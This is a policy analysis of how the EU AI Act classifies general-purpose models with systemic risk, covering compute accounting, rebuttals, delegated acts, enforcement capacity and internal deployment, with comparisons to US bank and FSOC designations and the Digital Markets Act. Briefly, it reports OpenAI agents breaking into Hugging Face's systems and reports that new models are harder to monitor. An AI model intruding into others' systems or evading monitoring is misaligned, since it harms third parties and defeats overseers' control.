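| Compute above a set number | An estimate that improves as training approaches | A running total | The final total | Rises only if the provider trains the model further |
| Benchmark score above a cut-off | A forecast from smaller models | Scores of unfinished versions | The finished model's score | May rise with better prompts or tools |
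| Capabilities that match the leading models | A forecast for its own model and a guess about its rivals' | A better forecast for its own model | A comparison with released models | Changes when a rival releases a stronger model |
| Expert finding that the model is dangerous | Little beyond experience with earlier models | Warning signs in early tests | Test results, but not the authority's conclusion | Evidence from incidents and misuse |
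| Users above a set figure | A sales forecast | A sales forecast | A fairly firm forecast if the model goes into an existing product | An actual count |
| Overall assessment under Annex XIII | Parameters, data and planned compute | The same, with better figures | Test results and tools as well | User numbers as well, but the outcome only when the Commission decides |

Compute is the only criterion in the table that a developer can assess fairly reliably before training. Under the others, the developer can reduce some of the uncertainty by testing its model. The rest concerns rivals' unreleased models or how much weight an official will give to the evidence, which testing can't resolve.

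The moment of release is also less clear than the table suggests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the AI Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer can therefore have duties under the Act before any customer has used the model directly.

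### What counts towards cumulative compute

A compute total depends on what the developer has to include. The European Commission counts the work that Recital 111 lists and any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters, such as reinforcement learning. Developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so they cannot lower the total by switching to faster, less exact arithmetic.

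A developer must count the compute it uses to generate synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. It can leave out failed data-generation experiments whose results it discards, and exploratory runs that improve the model only through what its engineers learn from them.

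The Commission also excludes safety tests and other evaluations, the training of teacher models for distillation, and the training of reward models. Its guidelines do not mention the case where a developer abandons part of the main run after a fault and restarts from an earlier saved version. The abandoned part probably doesn't count, because the final model contains none of its updates.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader count. They would include all the resources a developer uses to develop a system, including those used for abandoned branches and teacher models, because developers could use any exclusion to make the total look smaller. Their main exception is work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Under the Commission's rule, that training seems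 to count because it updates the parameters, so a developer close to the threshold has a small reason to do less of it.

The counting rules can also change while a developer is planning. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines still counted teacher models. Erben and colleagues note that a developer might choose a technique because it falls outside the count, then have to reconsider its release plans because the definition changed during training.

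### The error that the guidelines allow

Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 therefore does not settle whether the model exceeds the EU threshold.

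The margin applies to the estimate and does not change the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 1.04 × 10^25 still comes under the presumption, and has to notify the European Commission once it knows this.

Real errors are often smaller than 30 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula of six FLOP per parameter per token differed from a detailed calculation by about 6 percent. Forecasts based on hardware are less certain because chips typically reach 20 to 60 percent of their maximum speed when training language models, and the developer learns the exact rate only once training is under way.

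### A borderline case

Much can depend on the counting rules. In an invented example, a developer trains Hazel, a language model with 80 billion parameters, and a second model with 100 billion parameters to write synthetic data for Hazel.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs to choose a design | 4 × 10^23 | No |
| Training the second model | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Writing 6 trillion tokens of unpublished data, of which the developer keeps 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes, all of it |
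| Pre-training Hazel on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Safety tests | 1 × 10^23 | No |

The developer plans to spend 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 9.7 × 10^24 counts toward the threshold. That is 3 percent below the threshold and well within the margin of error. The European Commission's guidelines do not fully specify what the developer should do. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should monitor its compute, but may have to notify early if it can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross. With an estimate this close, it would be prudent to ask the AI Office before training starts.

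Small decisions could change Hazel's status. If the developer extends the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by a third, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. If it publishes the synthetic data, the total apparently falls by 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model is unchanged. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar move. They would generally exempt openly available resources, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released in, say, the six months before it began work on the model. If the Commission had kept its draft rule on teachers, the second model's training would probably have counted too, bringing the total to almost 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

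Only developers near the threshold have this problem. A developer that plans to use 2 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP knows in advance whether its model will cross the threshold under any of these rules.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that trains someone else's model further needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. If the number of parameters stays the same, the company can compare token counts instead. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion more.

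A company that cannot estimate the original model's compute is subject to a substitute limit. This limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic-risk status and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the guide figure for general-purpose models, if it does not. The substitutes are usually stricter than a limit based on the model's actual compute. For a model without systemic-risk status, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. Hazel's compute by that count is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of it is 2.8 × 10^24, about 85 times the substitute. If Hazel's developer disclosed its compute, its customers could use much more compute of their own before reaching the limit.

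A company that substantially modifies a model without systemic-risk status has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has that status, the company also takes on the safety duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold at present.

A one-third threshold seems too high if the aim is to detect changes in capability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Another company that did the same to a DeepSeek model would stay below the threshold. Because the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, the Commission could still treat that company as the provider, even if it had relied on the threshold to conclude that it was not.

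The rules also leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose another company trains Hazel with 2 × 10^24 more FLOP. The total rises to 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the modification uses less than a third of the original compute. Under the Commission's test, the company is therefore not a provider, and apparently nobody has to notify. Erben and colleagues recommend adding the original and later training compute together in such cases.

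### The cost of contesting

A developer that expects to rebut the presumption must still plan to comply with the duties, because under the European Commission's FAQ the duties end only once the developer learns that its arguments have succeeded. A developer that waited for the answer before complying, and then lost, would have been in breach since its model met the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market as well as impose fines.

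A cautious provider therefore complies while it argues, and winning saves only the costs that come after the decision. Let p be the chance of success, c the monthly cost of the duties, L the number of months the model will stay in use after the decision, and K the cost of preparing the case. Contesting is then worthwhile if

pcL > K.

For example, suppose a provider has a 30 percent chance of winning its case, the duties cost €200,000 a month, and the model will be on the market for 18 months. If the decision comes after six months, the expected saving is 0.3 × €200,000 × 12 = €720,000. If it comes after twelve, the expected saving is only €360,000, and a case that costs €500,000 to prepare is no longer worth bringing. The saving may be even smaller, because much of the safety work, such as securing the computers and testing the model before release, is done early.

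There is good reason not to suspend the duties while a provider contests them. Otherwise, providers with weak arguments could contest to buy time, and a dangerous model might spend months on the market without the required precautions. But the provider often has no finished model when it makes its case. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model's design and functions with those of existing models. They also propose further submissions after training and when the model is final, so that the provider could replace forecasts with results.

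### Making judgement more predictable

Some developers don't want a numerical threshold to be the only criterion. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as the more practical measure for now because providers have to track it anyway. It also calls for an alternative based on capabilities, but acknowledges that benchmarks become outdated too quickly to provide legal certainty on their own. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its test method and announcing changes before they apply.

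Worked examples would help with criteria that do not fit into a formula. The European Commission already uses them in its guidelines to explain which models are general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text probably qualifies, while one trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech does not, even though it generates text. The guidelines contain no comparable examples for the criteria in Annex XIII. A few hypothetical models with different test scores, tools and user numbers, each with the Commission's conclusion, would show companies how it weighs those criteria.

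A developer with an unusual model might still need an answer about its own case. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, but the guidelines don't make its informal answers binding. The closest thing to a binding answer is a decision accepting a provider's arguments, which holds until the facts change substantially, but a provider can get one only after notifying the Commission. A developer below the compute threshold has no equivalent. The Commission could give it an advance opinion saying that it would not designate the model as long as, for instance, the model had fewer than a stated number of users and was given no new tools. Writing these opinions would take up officials' time, including time spent on models that developers never build.

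Transition periods reduce the harm from a designation that a company did not foresee. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission also promised particular consideration for companies placing their first systemic-risk model on the market. These concessions eased the introduction of the law, but a provider whose model the Commission designates individually takes on the duties as soon as it learns of the decision. Giving providers a few extra months for documentation and other less urgent work would make designation less disruptive, while incident reporting could start at once.

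Developers need similar notice about compute thresholds, because the Commission can change them. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of where the threshold is likely to move. Training usually takes two to six months, so a developer could check the forecast before committing chips to a training run.

Finally, companies can learn from earlier decisions if they can read them. The Commission could publish the reasons it gives to providers, with trade secrets removed. Other companies learn less from private correspondence. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* finds that they reveal some of what the office expects from providers. Companies that received no request have to rely on second-hand accounts like this one.

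### Staying just below the line

A developer that knows exactly where the threshold is can also plan to stay below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that some techniques raise a model's capabilities while using less training compute, which might let developers avoid the extra duties. Under the EU's counting rules, a developer could rely more on a teacher model whose training does not count, or leave some of the later training to another company that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

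Casper and colleagues would make thresholds harder to avoid by setting separate ones for compute and cost, with either enough to trigger the duties. A developer could reduce its compute by replacing machine-written data, which take a lot of compute to generate, with data written by people, which take none. But human-written data are more expensive, so the switch would bring the developer closer to the cost threshold. Switching the other way would save money but use more compute. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that auditors could check.

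A compute threshold could also steer research away from promising methods, and Erben and colleagues give model merging as an example. The European Commission adds up the compute of models that a developer merges into one. Two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore exceed the threshold when merged, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the merged model is only slightly better than either.

There is little evidence so far that AI developers deliberately avoid regulation, and none of these works documents a company that reduced a training run to do so. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of an R1 model used to help train it. This shows how narrow accounting can make a project look cheap, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a law.

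An unusually large number of models just below 10^25 FLOP, with few just above it, would be a sign that developers are avoiding the threshold. Public data are too imprecise to show such a pattern, because outsiders' estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The leading companies are clearly not limiting their compute to avoid the threshold, since their largest runs are far above it. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below it, because the same safety duties take up a larger share of their budgets. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but this power will deter avoidance only if developers think the Commission is likely to use it.

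## How quickly regulators can act on a new model

The European Commission can respond to an unexpected model by changing the compute threshold for every provider or by designating that model alone. Designation is faster, but it can only add models to the regulated class. If the Commission thinks the threshold covers too many models, it has to raise it or accept providers' rebuttals one at a time.

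### Changing the threshold for everyone

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Changing the definition of systemic risk or the rebuttal procedure would take new legislation rather than a delegated act.

Article 97 sets out the steps, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces it as amended in July 2026. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, but the article sets no minimum time for this. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

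Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but can't amend it. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so two large countries can't block an act by themselves. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.

If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 February 2027, it would normally take effect in May, after a three-month objection period, or in August if that period were extended. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training run grows by about half in three months and more than doubles in six. A tenfold increase in the threshold would offset about 17 months of growth, and the objection period alone would take up between a sixth and a third of those months.

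### Designating one model

Article 52 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum or maximum time for designating a model. Most of the time probably goes into gathering evidence on the criteria in Annex XIII. Officials can run general benchmarks within days on a model that is already on sale. Tests of dangerous abilities take longer, and officials need the provider's help to learn the model's training compute and number of registered users.

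A provider has a right to be heard before its model is designated, even though Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't mention a hearing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people this right before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. Article 94 of the Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which allows at least ten working days for a reply unless the matter is urgent. These procedural rights seem to cover designations, although the Act doesn't expressly say so.

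The July 2026 amendments contain more detailed safeguards, including preliminary findings and access to the file. According to the text on the Council of the EU's website, these safeguards apply when the AI Office investigates certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, but not when the Commission designates a model.

A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation. The duties continue to apply during the case, though a judge can suspend them if the matter is urgent. A judgment commonly takes more than a year, by which time the model may be obsolete. EU judges also tend to overturn complex technical assessments only for a manifest error, so the hearing is likely to help a provider more than a lawsuit would.

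| | Changing the compute threshold | Designating one model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Every provider with a model between the old and new numbers | One provider |
| What the Commission must show | That the old number no longer reflects the state of the art | That the model has equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII |
| Whom it must hear | Experts from every member state | The provider |
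| Minimum wait | Three months, unless Parliament and the Council both waive it | Probably ten working days, less if urgent |
| When it takes effect | After the objection period | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Who can stop it | Parliament, the Council or a court | A court |

In a simple case, the Commission might spend two weeks testing a model, two weeks waiting for documents, two weeks hearing the provider and two weeks writing its decision. The model would be designated after about two months, sooner than even an uncontested delegated act would normally take effect. This is an estimate, because there is no known designation to compare it with.

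Designation becomes slow when many models need it at once. If 30 models below the threshold became dangerous at about the same time, the Commission would need separate evidence and a separate hearing for each. Lowering the threshold would cover them all with one act, but it would also cover any harmless models that used as much compute.

### The review of the 10^25 threshold

The Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least the summer of 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, combined with a rebuttal mechanism.

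Article 52 already lets providers rebut the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a broader or easier way to do so. The Commission could make some changes through its guidelines, for example by specifying what evidence it would accept, but it could not change the legal test in Article 52 by delegated act.

By then, the Commission had technical advice from outside experts at its Joint Research Centre, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 (JRC, 2025). In one of the resulting studies, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission says on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the existing threshold "is currently under review".

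The Commission then gave the review lower priority. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal Commission document that prioritized procedural rules for general-purpose models and postponed several other measures, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. This suggests that the Commission wanted to settle how it would enforce the Act before reconsidering which models the extra duties should cover.

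By April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. He presented the issue as a conflict between adapting the law to the market and keeping the law predictable.

In July 2026 legislators amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, and the revised Article 97 keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold. This is consistent with the Commission's preference a year earlier, reported by Bertuzzi, to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

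The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act by early December 2026, so the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission was slow to decide whether to start the Article 97 procedure, and a shorter objection period would not have prevented that delay. If it had adopted an act on the day of the September 2025 briefing, even an extended objection period would have ended in March 2026, well before enforcement began.

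The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would free roughly 50 models worldwide from the presumption by the end of 2026, and some of them may be dangerous. The Commission could designate those individually, but it would have to find them first. Keeping the threshold low requires providers of harmless models to comply or prove that they qualify for an exception, so much of the burden of the delay falls on smaller companies behind the frontier.

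The legal duty to act is also vague. The Commission "shall" change the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, but it largely decides when that is. The largest known training run is about 50 times the threshold, so it would be hard to argue that 10^25 still marks the most advanced models. A provider could argue in a rebuttal that it no longer does, without waiting for a new threshold.

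### No published designation or list

The European Commission does not appear to have published any designation or the list of models that Article 52 requires. Its August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the duties for models with systemic risk but doesn't name any model subject to them. The Commission's page on providers' obligations gives an email address for notifications but doesn't name any models either.

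Some models may have systemic-risk status despite the lack of a list, because a provider's duties don't depend on its model being listed. No designation is publicly known, which suggests that the Commission has so far either relied on the compute threshold alone or used its power to add models below it without telling the public.

Outsiders can't tell how well the procedure works because they don't know how many providers have notified the Commission, how many have contested the presumption or whether any have succeeded. A company that wants to build a product on someone else's model has to ask the provider whether the model is classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission may withhold trade secrets, but the name of a model that anyone can buy isn't secret, so it could publish at least a partial list of these models.

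The Commission has been reluctant to discuss individual models in other contexts too. When journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of leading models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* by Cornelißen (2026).

### Staff, experts and powers

The Commission had few means of investigating a provider between August 2025, when the duties for new models began, and August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers. It planned to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel during that year, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. Applications to join the panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of the twelve months.

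The panel has begun to meet, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will help with testing and evaluation. These experts can advise on difficult cases, but the AI Office's staff have to collect the evidence and write the decisions.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. If a thorough evaluation occupied four people for three months, 36 people could complete 36 evaluations a year if they did nothing else. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027. Not all of them will be on the EU market, but the staff must also read notifications, answer alerts and look for dangerous models below the threshold.

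The July 2026 amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office. In the Council's text, this promise is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure and includes no staffing figure. The amendments also give the office more work. It is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the office to investigate one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

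The European Commission describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers to send evidence to the AI Office, and another for companies that build products on a provider's model. For example, an employee could report that a training run used more compute than the provider had declared, or a business customer could report that a model was much more capable than its documentation suggested.

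Such reports matter because the AI Office has little independent information about compute. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for compute and test results. Without that capacity, a provider could avoid a threshold by underreporting its compute, and the Commission would be slow to find out.

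The Commission has far more legal power than staff to use it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Commission spokesman then warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

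In practice, the Commission has started by asking companies for information. By late November, according to Uuk, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of their safety incidents, the effects on the EU and the changes the companies had made since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

This was four months after the attack on Hugging Face, even though the companies involved were large, well known and already in contact with the Commission. Finding out what happened can therefore take longer than the formal steps of designating a model. Investigating an obscure company might take even longer, because officials would first have to learn how its model works and who uses it.

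### Models used only inside a company

Some of the most capable models have no customers, because a developer may use a new model for months before releasing it or keep it permanently for research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only a model's developer can use it. Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, considers automated AI research one of the most consequential and potentially worrying internal uses.

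The attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company that developed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Because the model was used only internally, counting its customers would not have warned of the risk.

Lawyers emphasize different parts of the Commission's rule on internal use. The law firm Weil advises in its briefing *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the AI Act generally doesn't cover models used only inside a company, with exceptions. Freshfields, another firm, lists certain internal uses among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. The actual dispute is about when internal use is essential to a product or service.

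Suppose, for example, that a company trains a model called Juniper with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company never sells Juniper, but 400 of its engineers use it to write software and design experiments for the company's next commercial model. The company could argue that Juniper is a research tool and that customers never depend on it. The Commission could reply that the commercial model would not exist in its present form without Juniper, and that Juniper is therefore essential to a product.

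In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds four ways to read Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, as covering internal models, and tests them against the exceptions in the same article. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

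The exception for scientific research seems too narrow to cover many internal models. If Juniper also answered customers' emails or checked the company's accounts, research would not be its sole purpose. Building a commercial product also probably does not count as scientific research. The exception for work before release is a bigger obstacle to regulation, because a company can describe months of ordinary internal use as testing.

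Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that intends to release a model must notify the Commission before training if it expects to pass the compute threshold, so the Commission should know about the model long before the public does. Plans for release matter much less under California's SB 53, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on training a model rather than selling it.

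Juniper's developer never plans to release the model. If the Act covers it anyway, the extra duties apply without any designation, because its compute is 30 times the threshold. If the Act doesn't cover it, the Commission can't designate it, however capable it may be.

Annex XIII also works poorly for a similar model trained with less compute. Two of its criteria are the numbers of business users and registered end-users, which would both be close to zero, so the Commission would have to rely on the model's size, data and capabilities. It could test the capabilities only if it knew that the model existed, and a developer who believes that the Act doesn't apply has no reason to report it. The Commission might learn of such a model only after an incident or from an employee who used the whistleblower channel.

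## What designation rules in banking and digital markets have shown

The European Commission has not published a designation of an AI model, so the best evidence on how such procedures work comes from older laws. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began designating banks and insurers whose failure could damage the whole economy. The EU later introduced similar designations for large digital platforms. Some of these laws use numerical thresholds, some rely on official judgement, and others combine the two. Some have been in use for more than a decade.

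### The $50 billion line for American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, became law in July 2010 and imposed stricter rules on every bank holding company (a parent company of one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in total assets. These banks had to hold more capital and more assets that could be sold easily, and pass regular stress tests. A bank could not rebut its classification, and its audited accounts left little room to dispute its size, so banks that disliked the threshold appealed to Congress. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, asked senators to raise the threshold.

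In May 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, shortly after Silicon Valley Bank had passed the old threshold. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it chose fairly light rules for most of them.

SVB's assets then tripled in two years, to about $210 billion. The bank failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Within days, officials decided that the failure of a bank below the threshold could threaten the financial system, and the government invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all of SVB's depositors, including those with deposits above the usual insurance limit.

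In its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also criticised its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and did too little about those they found. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's findings that the rule changes had given SVB lower capital and liquidity requirements, and that stricter ones "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

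This last finding is disputed. KQED points out that Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, as the Federal Reserve's chief bank regulator. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, objects that the Federal Reserve blamed the 2018 reform rather than inflation and its own tightening of financial conditions. But the review's claim about the rules doesn't depend on the reform being the main cause.

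SVB's failure is only partly evidence against fixed numbers. The bank was below the $250 billion line, but officials had discretion to apply stricter rules to banks of its size and had chosen not to. Total assets were also a poor measure of SVB's fragility, which came from a large share of uninsured deposits and a stock of long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, so a bank of the same size with different deposits might have survived.

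### How the Council designated MetLife

Dodd-Frank took a different approach to large financial companies that are not banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability.

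The Council's 2012 guidance used numerical thresholds only to select companies for closer examination. A company qualified if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other conditions, such as having $20 billion of debt. Officials then studied public information about the company and, finally, information they requested from the company itself. The Council's members voted on each designation.

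MetLife, one of the largest American insurers, entered the last stage in July 2013, and the Council designated it in December 2014. That stage took about 17 months for this one company, even though MetLife published detailed accounts and state regulators already supervised its insurance business.

The Council designated four companies in this way: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. Of the three insurers, only MetLife went to court, according to Business Insurance (2016). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported MetLife, the insurer sued in January 2015 and won on 30 March 2016.

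### Why the court set the designation aside

The court accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the Council may designate. But the judge called the process "fatally flawed" (Simpson Thacher, *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation*, 2016).

Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found, among other objections, that the Council had disregarded two definitions in guidance it had published years earlier. The guidance had led companies to expect the Council to assess how vulnerable they were to financial distress. The Council instead assumed that MetLife was already in distress and asked what would follow. The guidance also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to damage the wider economy significantly, but the Council did not estimate losses on that scale.

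She also objected that the Council had not considered what designation would cost MetLife. According to Dechert, the law firm that represented the Chamber of Commerce, she reasoned that without knowing the costs, the Council could not tell whether designation would do significantly more harm than good, so it could not show that designating MetLife was reasonable.

The judge found that the Council had failed to justify its decision by its own published standards and had left out a relevant factor, but she did not find that MetLife was safe. Publishing criteria therefore makes an authority's decisions more predictable and also lets companies hold it to those criteria in court. An authority that publishes no criteria can't be challenged for departing from them, but a court may ask why its decision isn't arbitrary.

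The government appealed and settled the case in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. By then, GE Capital had sold much of its business and the Council had removed its designation. The Council removed AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018. Eight years after Dodd-Frank, no company was still under the stricter supervision that designation allows.

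### Guidance that changes with the government

The Council has rewritten its approach several times, mostly after a change of president. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it decided to look first at risky activities across the financial system and to designate individual companies only as a last resort. Following the MetLife ruling, it would also weigh the costs and benefits of a designation and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance dropped these conditions and made designation easier.

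On 25 March 2026, the Council proposed returning largely to the 2019 approach. The law firm Debevoise writes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that this would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The Council would designate a company only if addressing activities could not deal with the risk adequately, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm. The proposal also includes an "off-ramp", in which the Council would name steps that could reduce the threat and allow time for them before designating a company (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

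An insurer could therefore have become easier to designate in 2023 and harder after 2026 without any change in its business. Congress had to pass a law to change the bank threshold, whereas the Council can propose new guidance by a vote of its members, most of whom are presidential appointees.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which dangerous companies the Council has missed. A numerical threshold at least lets them see which companies lie just below it. When an authority uses open judgement, outsiders have to wait until a company has failed and damaged others before they can be fairly sure that the authority missed it.

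### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses both numbers and judgement to decide which companies to regulate as "gatekeepers", meaning those that control an important channel between businesses and consumers, such as an app store or a social network. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway and hold an entrenched and durable position. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives the number used as a proxy for each condition.

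| Condition | Number that triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | Annual turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one |
| Important gateway | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | The user numbers hold for three financial years |

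Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate the company, which has six months to comply with its duties once designated. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets no deadline for a decision on a provider's arguments.

A company above the law's thresholds can argue that a service is not a gateway, and the Commission can open a market investigation if it is unsure. The Commission can also investigate a company below the thresholds and designate it on qualitative grounds, including its size and market position, the advantages it gets from data and from having many users, and how hard it would be for its customers to switch.

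In the first round, companies notified the Commission by early July 2023, and it designated six of them in September, within the deadline. Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU 'Gatekeeper' Label* lists the 22 services the decisions covered, including Google Search, the Apple App Store and TikTok.

### Apple's iMessage and other exceptions

Seven more services met the thresholds but were not designated. The Commission immediately accepted the arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It opened market investigations into Apple's messaging service iMessage and three Microsoft services: the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and an advertising service. In February 2024, after about five months, it decided that none of the four was an important gateway.

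Of the 29 services that had passed the thresholds, the Commission designated 22 and excused seven, or about a quarter. The thresholds had evidently covered some services that did not fit the law's purpose, and the rebuttal procedure removed them fairly quickly. The true rate of over-inclusion could be higher or lower, because the Commission may have excused too few services or too many.

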